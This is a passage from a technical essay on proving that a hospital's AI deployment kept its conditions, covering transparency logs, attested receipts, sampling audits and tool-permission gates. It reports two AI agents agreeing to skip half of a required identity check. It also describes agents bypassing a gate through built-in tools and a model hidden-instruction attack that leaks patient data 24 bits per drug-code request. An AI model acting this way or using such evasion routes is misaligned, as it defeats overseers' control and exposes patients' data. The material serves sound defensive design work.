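An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose the fourth entry, with hash 42, is the recommendation of 50 milligrams, and the regulator already has the root, 78. The hospital sends the entry and three values: 36, 57 and 15. The regulator calculates:

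- 36 × 3 + 42 = 150, so 50
- 57 × 3 + 50 = 221, so 21
- 21 × 3 + 15 = 78, which matches the root.

If the hospital had changed the entry so that its hash was 43, the same steps would give 81. The regulator needed three hashes to check one of eight entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Checking an entry in a log of 2^20 entries, about a million, takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

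A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the regulator saved the root on Monday, when the tree had six entries. That root combined the value for the first four entries, 21, with the value for the third pair, 40, to get 21 × 3 + 40 = 103, which gives 03 when only the last two digits are kept. On Tuesday the tree has eight entries, and the hospital sends the values 21, 40 and 95. The regulator recomputes Monday's root from 21 and 40. It then combines 40 and 95 to get 40 × 3 + 95 = 215, which gives 15, and combines 21 and 15 to get 21 × 3 + 15 = 78, which is Tuesday's root.

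Both calculations use the value 21, which summarises the first four entries. If the hospital had altered the fourth entry overnight, it would need 21 to reproduce Monday's root and a different value to reach Tuesday's. According to Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof for a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

### Logs that show different versions

A dishonest log operator can keep two trees, showing the regulator one that omits the fatal recommendation and the patient's lawyer one that includes it. Entries are added to each tree correctly, so every proof within it is valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods do not catch this, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

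Witnesses reduce the need for that trust. A witness is an independent service that stores the latest root it has seen from a log. When the log presents a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and adds its signature only if the proof is valid. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, that signature means that the root belongs to the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen at a stated time.

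A single witness might have seen only one of the two trees. A post on the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a transparency-log project, points out that a witness's signature means only that the witness has not seen a conflicting version. Its signature on the first root it sees means even less, since it has nothing to compare that root with. Another Sigsum post explains that if two parties trust entirely different witnesses, the log can show one tree to the first party and its witnesses and a different tree to the second, and nobody will notice.

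The usual solution is to require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses in one shared pool. With five witnesses and a minimum of three, any two sets of signatures have at least one witness in common, and an honest witness would not sign both trees. With a minimum of four, any two sets share at least three witnesses, who would all have to be corrupt for both trees to get enough signatures, but the log would stall whenever two witnesses were offline.

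The witnesses also need to be independent of one another. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 small dedicated devices held by trusted custodians around the world. One team operates all of them, and transparency.dev says more independent operators would make the system stronger. Software can also fail to check that confirmations are independent. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) listed such a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking software signatures. A user could require confirmation from several logs, but the library didn't check that the confirmations came from different logs, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement alone.

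The provider, the regulator and the insurer may be enough to witness the hospital's log, without a worldwide network. Their interests conflict, which makes them good witnesses for one another. Witnesses handle only roots and proofs, so none of the three would see patient data in this role.

For the same reason, a witness cannot tell whether an entry is true. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, warns that people often check that a log works correctly but forget to check its contents. A log could have valid proofs and five honest witnesses and still contain only the entries the hospital chose to submit.

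### Logging before release

To get completeness, the designer can make the log entry a condition of the answer. The measured program is the only route by which the model's text leaves the enclave, and it follows these steps:

1. The model writes an answer, which stays in protected memory.
2. The program creates an entry with the next number in sequence, the question and the answer, in hashed or encrypted form. It signs the entry and sends it to a log that someone outside the hospital runs.
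3. The log adds the entry and returns a signed root with an inclusion proof.
4. The program checks the proof, and checks that the new root is consistent with the last one it received.
5. The program releases the answer to the doctor.

If the hospital blocks the log entry, the doctor gets no answer. Attestation shows that this is the program running, but a reviewer has to confirm that its code can't release any part of the answer another way, such as in an error message.

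The acknowledgement should prove that the entry is already in the log. A certificate log can return a signed timestamp as a promise to add the certificate later, but a dishonest operator could break that promise. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) requires a service to register a statement before it releases the proof. It also lets the service register statements in batches, which reduces the work per statement but makes each doctor wait for the next batch.

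Gloria Z suggests a looser arrangement, in which the measured software logs metadata for each run and sends a summary to a transparency log at regular intervals. This avoids the wait, but if the interval is an hour, the hospital can switch off the server after 59 minutes and lose the record of everything since the last summary.

Logging before release also delays the text users see. Chatbots usually display words as the model produces them, but the program would have to hold back the whole answer, or log and release it a paragraph at a time.

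A log entry shows that an answer was ready, but not that anyone read it. The server could crash between steps 3 and 5, so the log may contain answers that no doctor received. An investigator should expect a few such entries, which are much less serious than missing ones.

### Restarts, outages and second instances

An enclave loses its memory when it restarts, so the program has to get the last entry number and root from outside the enclave. If it saves them in an encrypted file on the hospital's disk, the hospital cannot read or edit the file but can replace it with yesterday's copy. If yesterday's log ended at entry 5,000 and today's at 5,400, the restarted program would then number its next entry 5,001 and continue from yesterday's root.

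The program can avoid this by getting the latest root from the outside log instead of the disk. It should send a nonce with the request, or the hospital could replay an old reply. The new session's first entry can then name the old session's last entry and include the new attestation report, which links the two signing keys.

When the log is unavailable, the program must either stop answering or answer without a record. A log that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. At 40,000 questions a day, the hospital would lose about 14,600 answers a year if the program stopped during outages, and leaving doctors without the model's advice could harm patients. But if the program keeps answering, an administrator can get an unrecorded answer by unplugging a cable.

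One compromise is to give the program a fixed allowance of answers it can release during an outage, perhaps 500. It would store their log entries in encrypted form and send them when the connection returns. The hospital could destroy the stored entries, but the log would be missing at most 500. After a restart, the program should have no allowance until the log has acknowledged a new entry. Otherwise the hospital could use up the allowance, restart the server and get 500 more answers.

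A second log would also help. If the two fail independently and the program needs an acknowledgement from just one of them, both are down at the same time for only about half a minute a year. The regulator must then read both logs, and must also trust both, since a corrupt one could acknowledge entries and discard them.

None of this covers a model running outside the approved program, such as one in the second virtual machine that could run unmonitored on the hospital's own hardware. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that limiting it to a single instance requires tying it to hardware. Attested key release ties the encrypted weights to hardware. A regulator can compare the provider's record of released keys with the log and ask about any server that received a key but never started a logging session.

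That comparison doesn't help if the weights came from somewhere else. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already has in production, but Ansari found that this readiness assumes the deployer cooperates. None was adequate against a deployer with the capabilities of a state. A hospital is a much weaker opponent, but as the deployer it may not cooperate.

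### Receipts for single answers

A patient or doctor may want evidence about one answer without going through the log. A receipt is a signed record that ties one input and output to the model and the attested machine that produced it. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format for these receipts.

The proposal is an internet-draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and the IETF has not endorsed it. The July 2026 version expires on 6 January 2027 unless Tsyrulnikov renews it. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), an IETF draft from August, lists Tsyrulnikov's format alongside competing proposals for receipts that record an AI agent's actions or a machine's access decisions.

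A receipt in Tsyrulnikov's format is usually smaller than a kilobyte. It uses COSE_Sign1, a standard compact envelope for signed data, and a 64-byte Ed25519 signature. An outsider can check some of its 16 required fields more fully than others.

| Fields | Who can confirm them |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the model files, the request and the response | Anyone with the same files or text |
| Hash of the attestation report, and the enclave's measurements | A verifier that obtains and checks the report |
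| Issuer, time, receipt identifier, format, model name, model version, policy version, sequence number, running time, peak memory, security mode | Nobody: the software asserts them |

Eleven of the 16 fields are therefore only as reliable as the software that wrote them. The security mode field can be "production" or "evaluation", and Tsyrulnikov forbids verifiers from treating "production" as evidence of anything. The field lets test software truthfully label its own receipts as "evaluation" so that real users can reject them.

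The format allows two levels of checking, and a verifier must state which one it used. The basic level checks the signature and structure, which shows only that someone holding the key signed the claims. The full level also checks the attestation report, confirms that it covers the signing key and compares the measurements. If the verifier didn't confirm that the report covers the key, an attacker with a stolen signing key could attach receipts to another machine's report.

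Tsyrulnikov's software performs the full check only for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. On Intel TDX, it still keeps the key's evidence separate from the report that the receipt cites, so those receipts pass only the basic level. The draft defines no format for AMD's processors and leaves out GPUs. A receipt from a server with an H100 must not serve as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode, so a hospital running a large model would need separate evidence of that.

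The draft acknowledges other omissions. As with any output binding, the hashes alone do not prove that the model produced the response. The model hash identifies files, but the server may run a compressed version of them. The attestation report usually dates from start-up and the timestamp comes from the software's own clock, so a later auditor cannot establish when the model answered. An optional nonce shows that a receipt is fresh, but only to the person who sent the nonce.

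Receipts also do not prove that none are missing. Each one has a sequence number, but the numbering restarts whenever the software does, a gap doesn't make a receipt invalid, and the latest receipts could be missing without leaving a gap. Tsyrulnikov leaves completeness to outside mechanisms, such as a rule that the software must submit every receipt to a log.

The IETF has already standardised a log that could hold these records. The SCITT architecture, published by Birkholz and colleagues in June 2026, extends the idea of certificate logs to signed statements of any kind, although its examples all concern software. An issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service checks it against a published policy and adds it to an append-only record. The service must show everyone the same sequence of entries and keep enough information for auditors to repeat its checks.

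The service then returns a signed proof that the statement is in the log, which SCITT also calls a receipt. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines its format. The sample proof in the SCITT document comes from a log with eight entries and contains three hashes, like the toy example. Tsyrulnikov's receipts lack some information that SCITT requires, so the hospital would have to wrap each one in a second signed statement, and neither document specifies how.

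Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can submit some statements and withhold others. They propose that relying parties reject any statement that lacks a proof from a log they trust. This could work well for certificates, because websites don't control their visitors' browsers and would have a strong reason to log their certificates if browsers refused unlogged ones. But the hospital owns its doctors' computers and could configure them to accept unlogged statements, so the rule would be more useful on a patient's phone, which the hospital doesn't own.

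SCITT also permits an exception when someone steals a service's signing key. The service can then return its record to an earlier point and start again from there. An accident investigator would not find the hospital's genuine entries after that point unless someone else had a copy.

### Finding missing entries by sampling

Reading the log will not reveal what is missing from it. An auditor needs a separate record of some outputs, and can then check whether each one appears in the log. If a fraction f of outputs is missing and the auditor checks n outputs, chosen independently and at random, the chance of finding at least one omission is:

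P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of outputs is missing from the log, each random check has a probability of 1 − f of finding a logged output, so the probability that n independent checks all miss the problem is (1 − f)^n. If 1% of outputs are missing, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing output.

| Share of outputs missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 300 checks find one |
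|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 0.03% |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the log, unless the sample is a large share of it. For example, in a log of exactly a million outputs, the auditor could find the one omission for certain by checking them all. If a hospital leaves out 1% of its outputs, ten checks a day would probably expose it within a month, by which time it would have left out about 12,000.

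If a hospital administrator removes only the fatal recommendation from the log, 300 sampled checks will almost certainly miss the deletion. Logging each answer before releasing it protects against this, and so does a doctor or patient who kept the answer. Keeping receipts is practical because they are small. A doctor who asks 40 questions on each of 250 working days would collect less than 10 megabytes of them a year.

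The auditor's record must come from outside the hospital's control. Doctors could keep copies of the outputs they receive, but they work for the hospital, and an administrator who knew which doctors kept copies could log those doctors' outputs carefully and neglect the rest. Patients are more independent but see few of the outputs.

A network device can monitor far more. Gloria Z describes a gateway that carries all of a site's encrypted traffic and lets an auditor pick packets at random. The operator has to prove that each chosen packet belongs to a commitment it made earlier, for instance with an inclusion proof. It must make the commitment before it knows which packets the auditor will pick, or it could log only those. The auditor also has to be sure that nobody can read the model's answers on a screen connected behind the gateway.

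A mismatch can have an innocent cause. A doctor might paste an answer into a letter and correct a typo, and the hash would no longer match. If innocent mismatches occur in one check in a thousand, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one. The regulator should therefore investigate a first mismatch before punishing anyone.

### Who may read the log

A complete log of the hospital's model would contain nearly every patient's medical history. Ansari notes that monitoring each query, unlike monitoring a training run, directly affects users' privacy.

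The hospital could send only hashes to the log and keep the text itself. But short or predictable text is easy to guess from its hash, as Tsyrulnikov warns. Suppose each answer names one of 10,000 patients, one of 500 drugs and one of 20 doses in fixed wording. A single graphics card can hash all 100 million possible answers in less than a second and find the one that matches.

To prevent this, the program adds a salt, which is a long random number, to the text before hashing it, so a stranger would have to guess the salt as well as the text. Anyone with a legitimate reason to check the entry then needs the salt too. The program could give it to the doctor along with the answer, but if the only other copy were on the hospital's disk, the hospital could delete it and nobody could confirm what the entry said. Investigators also need the text itself, because they can't recover the answer from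 its hash if the hospital has lost it.

The program encrypts each question, answer and salt inside the enclave and sends them to outside storage, so the storage service can't read the text and the hospital can no longer destroy the only copy. The program releases the answer only after the storage service and the log have both acknowledged receipt.

Somebody then has to hold the decryption key. A regulator that holds it alone can read every entry, and a hospital that holds it alone can refuse to open any that incriminate it. The key can instead be split into three shares, one each for the hospital, the regulator and a patients' ombudsman, so that any two shares rebuild it. The regulator and the ombudsman could then open an entry despite the hospital's objections, but the regulator could not browse the log on its own. Rebuilding could be restricted to an enclave that opens the requested entries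 and logs each request.

Routine checks may not need a human reader. Gloria Z describes safety classifiers that scan every input and pass flagged material to another private AI system, which decides what to do. Attestation could show the regulator that the agreed scanning software ran and that it had no way to send out unflagged text. The classifier would still miss some misuse and flag some innocent questions, so the key-holders would need an appeals procedure.

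Hashing and encryption do not hide the pattern of use. Entry times and volumes could reveal a busy night in the emergency department, and receipts signed with the same key can be traced to the same server. Tsyrulnikov suggests changing keys regularly, with separate attestation for each. He also allows software to put the same sequence number on every receipt to make them harder to link. A regulator that relies on the log should not accept constant sequence numbers, because it would lose the easiest way to notice missing entries.

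## Proving that tool permissions were bounded

The hospital's third deployment condition is that the model can call only two tools, one that searches patient records and one that checks for drug interactions. A model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and acting on the results, is called an agent. An agent produces only text, so to use a tool it writes the tool's name and the details of its request. Ordinary software around the agent can then make the call or block it.

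If the hospital says that it kept this condition, it could be making any of three claims:

| Claim | Does attestation support it? |
|---|---|
| The server loaded a policy that lists the two tools | Yes, if the measurement covers the policy |
| Every tool call passed through a program that applies the policy | Yes, if the measurement covers that program and the agent has no other route out |
| The effects of the calls stayed within what the policy's author intended | No |

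The simplest way to prove that the server loaded the policy is to fix the set of tools at start-up and include it in the launch measurement. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) explain in *Who Governs the Machine?* that an attestation report would then show that nobody had altered the tools since they were approved, and that the agent had no other tools during that session. It would not show that the tools suited the task or that their code had no flaws.

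Attestation cannot establish what effects an agent's actions will have. If a program follows a path fixed in its code, you can mostly predict its behavior by measuring the code. An agent works out its path as it runs, so the same measured software can take a harmless action for one doctor and a harmful one for another.

### A gate that holds the keys

In the standard design, the agent runs in a closed compartment, and a small measured program, the gate, stands between it and everything else. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient can take ibuprofen:

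1. The model writes a request to the record search, with the patient's number.
2. The gate checks the request against the policy, including the tool's name, the details of the request and how many calls the agent has already made.
3. If the request passes, the gate adds the secret key that the records system requires and sends it on. The agent has only a placeholder, which the records system would reject.
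4. The gate signs a record of the request, its decision and the hash of the policy it applied.
5. The gate passes the result back to the model, which may then ask for the interaction checker.

Leaving the policy to the model's own judgement works much less well. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models on eight attacks based on documented agent failures. The models that completed the evaluation refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. When a gate on a separate machine checked every call, no attack succeeded against any model, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a separate trial in which two AI agents agreed to skip half of an identity check that their policy required.

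The hospital's gate could be attacked by the model, which might follow malicious instructions hidden in a patient's record, or by the administrator who controls the host machine. Many designs deal only with the model. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a gate that decides on every outgoing connection, signs each decision and records any gaps in its own record, but it assumes that the attacker does not control the host. That assumption is reasonable for a company worried about its own agent, but it would not satisfy a regulator worried about the company, which controls the host.

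*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that treats the host as hostile. Omega runs on hardware like the hospital's, an AMD confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. Its policies can limit which servers and tools an agent uses, what it sends them and how often, and can require the user's approval. In one example, a hidden instruction tells a shopping agent that guitars must be bought in pairs, and a limit of one purchase blocks the second guitar. Each answer comes with a report that covers hashes of the request, the policy and the result, so a regulator could see which policy applied to that answer.

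Omega's security depends on AMD's privilege levels, which are supposed to stop an agent from tampering with the policy engine in the same virtual machine. The prototype did not include this separation, and nobody has yet tested whether an agent could break through it. Bodea and colleagues estimated that it would add less than 0.1% to task time.

### Routes around the gate

The boundary an operator declares can differ from the one in effect, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that the company believed were isolated turned out not to be. A gate has the same weakness, because its signed records cover only the calls that reach it.

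Kodathala saw this happen in tests with two common agent programs that came with their own tools for running commands, opening files and browsing the web. When those tools stayed on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the gate, so the gate's log was accurate but showed nothing wrong.

Finding every route is difficult even for the system's designer. An early version of *Governed MCP* (2026) claimed that all 123 routes from its agents to the rest of the system passed through a check. After building a tool to list and test the routes, the author withdrew that claim and reported 59 routes, 43 of them with a check. A regulator should ask the hospital's supplier for a list of routes showing which ones have a check, and for the results of running a hostile program in the agent's place.

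*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) reduces the number of routes around the gate by putting the agent and the gate in separate confidential virtual machines. If both were in one machine, an agent that took over the operating system would also control the gate. The agent's machine has no usable network connection or disk of its own, and firmware allows it to share memory only with the gate's machine. The gate's attestation report includes that memory restriction, so a verifier can check both that the gate is running and that the agent is confined.

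Airlock also applies the rule of logging before release to network connections, opening a new encrypted web connection only after an outside ledger has recorded it, which takes 259 milliseconds on average. Across 12 test tasks, each run six times, the average task took 85.7 seconds in an ordinary set-up, 91.4 seconds with Airlock alone and 95.0 seconds with Airlock and the ledger. Users would barely notice the delay because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

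The hospital could not install Airlock today. Airlock uses a security design from the chip company Arm. No processor with that design was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock's speed on a small development board that imitates one. A version for AMD or Intel processors would need those companies' help.

Neither system can close two remaining routes, both of which exist because the hospital is the operator. Having the gate hold the keys works well for tools that belong to someone else, such as a drug company's database, because the owner can give a key to the gate alone. But the hospital owns its records system and can issue as many keys as it likes, so for that tool the assurance has to come entirely from the closed compartment around the agent.

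The model's answers also leave the compartment. An administrator could run a short script on an ordinary computer to scan the doctors' screens for lines beginning "SEND EMAIL" and send whatever follows. The model would then have a third tool, although only text going to a doctor would have passed through the gate. Attesting the enclave cannot reveal the script. A complete log of outputs would help, since an investigator could notice that some answers looked like commands.

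### Proof-of-Guardrail

The fullest public test of this kind of evidence concerns guardrails, programs that check an agent's inputs, tool calls and replies and block unsafe ones. Many companies say their agents have one, but users cannot tell whether it is switched on. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a developer prove that a particular guardrail ran, without revealing how the agent works.

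The guardrail is open source. A wrapper program that contains it starts first in an enclave, and the hardware platform measures the wrapper. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover. When a user asks a question, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and returns an attestation report bound to a hash of the question and the reply. The user can check this report against the public code.

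Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. They ran it in an Amazon Nitro enclave and connected it to the messaging service Telegram. Inside the enclave, the agent could reach a model only through a local relay, which passed every input, tool call and output to the guardrail. They tested two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki checks factual claims by searching the web.

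They then tampered with the system, and verification failed every time. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100, and the reply in another 100. This is expected if the hashes and signatures work, so the trials mainly show that the software has no obvious mistakes. None of them involved an agent trying to get around the guardrail.

Running in the enclave made each step 25% to 38% slower:

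| Step | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Reply, in the content test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Fact-checker | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Reply, in the fact-checking test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

Times varied a lot between replies, so the percentages are rough. Producing a report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

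A Nitro enclave has to keep its whole software system in memory, so the server cost $0.192 an hour, when a small machine at $0.0104 would otherwise have been enough. Over a year of continuous use, that comes to about $1,680 instead of $91, or 18 times as much. The difference could matter to a hobbyist with a chatbot, but a hospital that already pays for confidential GPUs could ignore it.

The guardrail's accuracy is a bigger problem. On the unsafe cases in the content test, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54. So out of every 100 messages it flagged, 41 were safe, and out of every 100 unsafe messages, it missed 46. The F1 score combines the two figures:

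F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 ÷ (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

A perfect filter would score 1. A user could therefore receive a valid proof with an unsafe reply, and nothing would have malfunctioned.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. They note that the guardrail can make mistakes and that, because it is open source, a dishonest developer can download it and practise until the agent's harmful replies get past it. The agent could also attack the guardrail from inside the enclave, for example by running commands. They suggest letting the developer load only written instructions, with no executable code.

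Their set-up has two further gaps. Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, so the report shows that the enclave sent text to that company, but not which filter the company ran. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services. In the Telegram version, the hash covered the reply but not the question, so someone could present a reply such as "Yes, that dose is safe", with its report, as the answer to a different question.

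The hospital's tool condition suits this kind of proof better than content filtering does. A filter will sometimes be wrong about whether a reply is unsafe, because that is a matter of judgement. Checking whether a tool is one of two on a list requires no judgement, so a short program can get it right every time. Proof that the program ran is then nearly as good as proof that the agent called no other tool through it.

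### Evidence for a single action

A list of permitted tools doesn't show whether a particular call is a good idea at the time. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes requiring evidence for each high-risk action, much as a pharmacist asks for a prescription without asking how the doctor reached the diagnosis. In that paper, "attestation" means a signed statement from an independent service and usually involves no special hardware.

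In the main example, an agent has written some software and wants to release it to users. It cannot do so itself, because only a central hub has the authority. The agent acts as a courier:

1. It tells the hub what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects a signed statement from each of three services, which run the software's tests, manage code reviews and scan for security flaws. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
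3. The agent gives the statements to the hub, which checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and then applies its policy.
4. If the policy allows the release, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a log that others can check.

The policy requires that the tests passed, that they exercised at least 80% of the code, that at least two people approved it and left no unresolved comments, and that the scan found no critical or high-severity flaws. In Salfeld-Nebgen's sample statement, the tests passed and exercised 94.2% of the code. Here is how the hub would treat several attempts:

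| What the agent presents | Hub's decision |
|---|---|
| 94.2% of the code tested, two approvals, no open comments, no serious flaws | Allowed |
| The same, but with one unresolved comment | Refused by the policy |
| A test result that the agent has changed from 74% to 84% | Refused because the signature fails |
| A clean security scan from yesterday's release | Refused because the identifier belongs to another request |

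The same method could help the hospital if it later wanted the model to write prescriptions. In a second example, the hub requires signed statements from the patient's record system, a drug-interaction service and the authority that licenses doctors to prescribe controlled drugs. The provider could then allow the model to prescribe when it has these statements, instead of banning prescribing completely.

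If the hospital ran the hub on an ordinary server, an administrator could bypass the policy, so the provider would want the hub in an enclave with a measured policy. The hospital also runs the record system, so it could sign a false statement that a patient has no allergies. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub could not detect this, and that facts can change between the check and the action. Short expiry times shorten that gap.

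Salfeld-Nebgen also accepts that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through steps that each have proper evidence. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for shared supercomputers that is meant to check behaviour more broadly. It attests whether an agent's observed actions fit limits derived from its authorised job, and compares the actions of agents across the cluster. This comes closer to what the policy's author intended, but a person or program still has to translate the job into limits, and the value of the evidence depends on how well they do so.

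### Permissions in signed agent credentials

So far, the list of tools has been a file inside the hospital's enclave, where the owner of an outside tool cannot see it. The provider could instead put the list in a signed credential that the agent presents to each tool. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes writing such limits into a signed token when people delegate work to agents.

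Ordinary access tokens are too coarse to limit how an agent uses a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an "email.send" permission, which does not specify the task, the recipient or what the message may contain. An agent with that permission could email a patient an appointment reminder, but it could also email the patient's medical history to a newspaper.

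*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that names the model and includes a hash of its full set of tools, with their versions and permissions. Before each use, a verifier hashes the agent's current set and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. If the hospital added an e-mail tool, the certificate would stop working until someone reauthorised it. In Zhou's basic version, the check takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

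Zhou argues that this is still necessary with an enclave, because many agents can discover new tools after launch. But the certificate also needs the enclave. If the hospital's own software reports which tools are in use, it could list the two approved ones while using three. A measured gate that computes the hash itself would solve both problems.

Agents may also pass work to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues explain that each handover should only narrow the permissions, so an agent that can only read records could not give a helper the right to edit them. No production-ready standard yet lets a tool trace a chain of handovers back to the person who started it. They also note that a valid credential identifies the agent making a request but doesn't show what that agent will do next.

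A limit on total use requires a count shared by all servers. Suppose the hospital may make 1,000 record searches a day and has made 999. Two servers could each check the count, find one search left and run it, exceeding the limit. *Provable Authority* (2026), which deals mainly with transactions, avoids this by reserving the amount against the limit in a single step and only then issuing a single-use permission.

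### Two permitted tools and a forbidden result

Suppose the hospital lets doctors see a patient's HIV status only if they treat that patient. The record search follows this rule by hiding HIV medicines from everyone else. The interaction checker takes a patient's number and a proposed drug, checks the drug against every medicine the patient takes, and returns a warning if it finds an interaction.

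A curious doctor gives the model a neighbour's name. The model uses the record search to find the neighbour's patient number, then asks the drug-interaction checker about a drug that interacts with HIV medicines and few others. From the resulting warning, the doctor can infer that the neighbour takes HIV medicines, which the record search had kept hidden. Both tools are on the permitted list, their calls pass through the gate, and the log contains two correctly signed approvals.

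Kurtz and Krawiecka call this the composition problem and suggest scoring the risk of combinations separately from attesting each tool. The gate can also keep a record of each session. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a system that uses this record to reject prohibited combinations of actions. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes labelling data by sensitivity so that the gate can block it from being sent to a tool with a lower clearance.

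Labels would not help here if the gate blocked only the sensitive warnings, because the doctor could learn the same information from the refusal. The gate would have to refuse every interaction check on patients the doctor does not treat, whatever medications those patients take, and that rule is easy to write once someone has thought of the problem.

A short list of tools is less dangerous and easier to review thoroughly. A reviewer has one pair to consider with two tools, but 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three with 20 tools, before counting different orders and requests.

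### A permitted request that carries data out

Suppose the interaction checker belongs to an outside company, and the gate lets the agent send requests only to that company's website. If the requests can include free text, the model could add a patient's name and diagnosis, and the gate would let the request through because the address is permitted. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised services from Airlock's guarantees for this reason.

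The gate can do better by checking the content as well as the address. It could accept only two codes from a fixed list of drugs, with no other text. That stops accidental leaks and most clumsy attacks, but the choice of drugs can still carry a message. If the list has 4,096 drugs, which is 2^12, each code can carry 12 bits:

2 codes × 12 bits = 24 bits per request

50 characters × 8 bits = 400 bits

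400 ÷ 24 = 16.7, so 17 requests

If someone at the company knew the code, a model following hidden instructions could therefore send out a 50-character name and diagnosis in 17 requests that each look like a normal question about two drugs. A limit on requests would slow this down, but a doctor with a quota of 40 questions a day could easily ask enough to cover the 17 requests. The provider could remove the problem by keeping a copy of the drug database inside the enclave, so that no request leaves, but it would then need a way to update the copy safely.

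### A tool server outside the enclave

Most tools run on someone else's computer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for agents, places external tools outside the attested boundary. It defines tool-call integrity as a guarantee that infrastructure operators cannot alter calls and that calls go out only under the intended policy. A system could meet that definition even if the tool did something harmful with the call it received.

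Agents often connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which each server lists the tools it offers. Once an agent has signed in to a server, it can normally use every tool on that list. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) adds two checks. The server publishes a signed statement of its identity and how sensitive the data it handles may be, and the agent's side keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server. In Metere's example, an agent is allowed to search and draft e-mail through Google's Gmail server. If a malicious message causes the agent to call a tool named "delete_everything", the software blocks the call before sending anything.

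A server can also change a tool after passing these checks, such as by altering the inputs it accepts. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* proposes that the server sign a record of each tool's definition, version and supporting software. The agent's side would compare this record with the approved one before every call, but the server writes the records itself. For tools with secret source code, the hash in Zhou's certificate covers only the public description, so a change to the code would go unnoticed if the description stayed the same.

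Metere says that the design does not stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools. This is a serious gap in the hospital's case, because the hospital runs the record search. An administrator could change it so that a search for "patient 4417, notify family" also sends an e-mail, and the gate would still record a permitted search. To rule this out, the record search would have to run in its own enclave, and the gate would have to check that enclave's attestation report before sending it anything. For a tool that somebody else runs, the provider may have to rely on a contract instead.

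### Changing the policy after launch

If the launch measurement covers the policy, every policy change requires a new reference value and a restart. That works for the list of two tools, which should rarely change. Restarting would be a nuisance for rules that the hospital adjusts every week, so a gate may need to accept new policies while it runs.

A safe gate would accept only policies the provider has signed, and would record each policy's hash in a run-time register or in the log. Airlock logs every policy it loads, so an investigator can match each decision to the rules in force at the time.

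An administrator could still restore an old policy, much as they could restore an old software image. If version 4 allowed web browsing during a trial and version 5 removed it, the provider's signature on version 4 would still be valid. The gate should therefore refuse any version lower than the highest it has seen, and get that number from an outside log after a restart.

The policy can also change before an action finishes. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message for which someone withdraws approval. A gate that checked only when the agent wrote the message would still let it through, so the gate should check again at sending time.

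The rule about HIV status depends on the list of patients each doctor treats, which changes even faster. Neither the provider nor the chip has this information, so the gate has to accept the hospital's list. An administrator could add the curious doctor to the neighbour's care team for five minutes, and the gate would correctly apply the rule to a false list. The gate can log every version of the list, so an investigator might later notice the five-minute change and ask the doctor about it.

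## When the hardware evidence cannot be trusted

All the evidence described so far depends on the hospital being unable to make its processor sign a statement that software is running when it isn't. This is why the five-minute change to the care team leaves a trace. But the processor sits in the hospital's own building, and its maker never promised to protect it from the building's owner.

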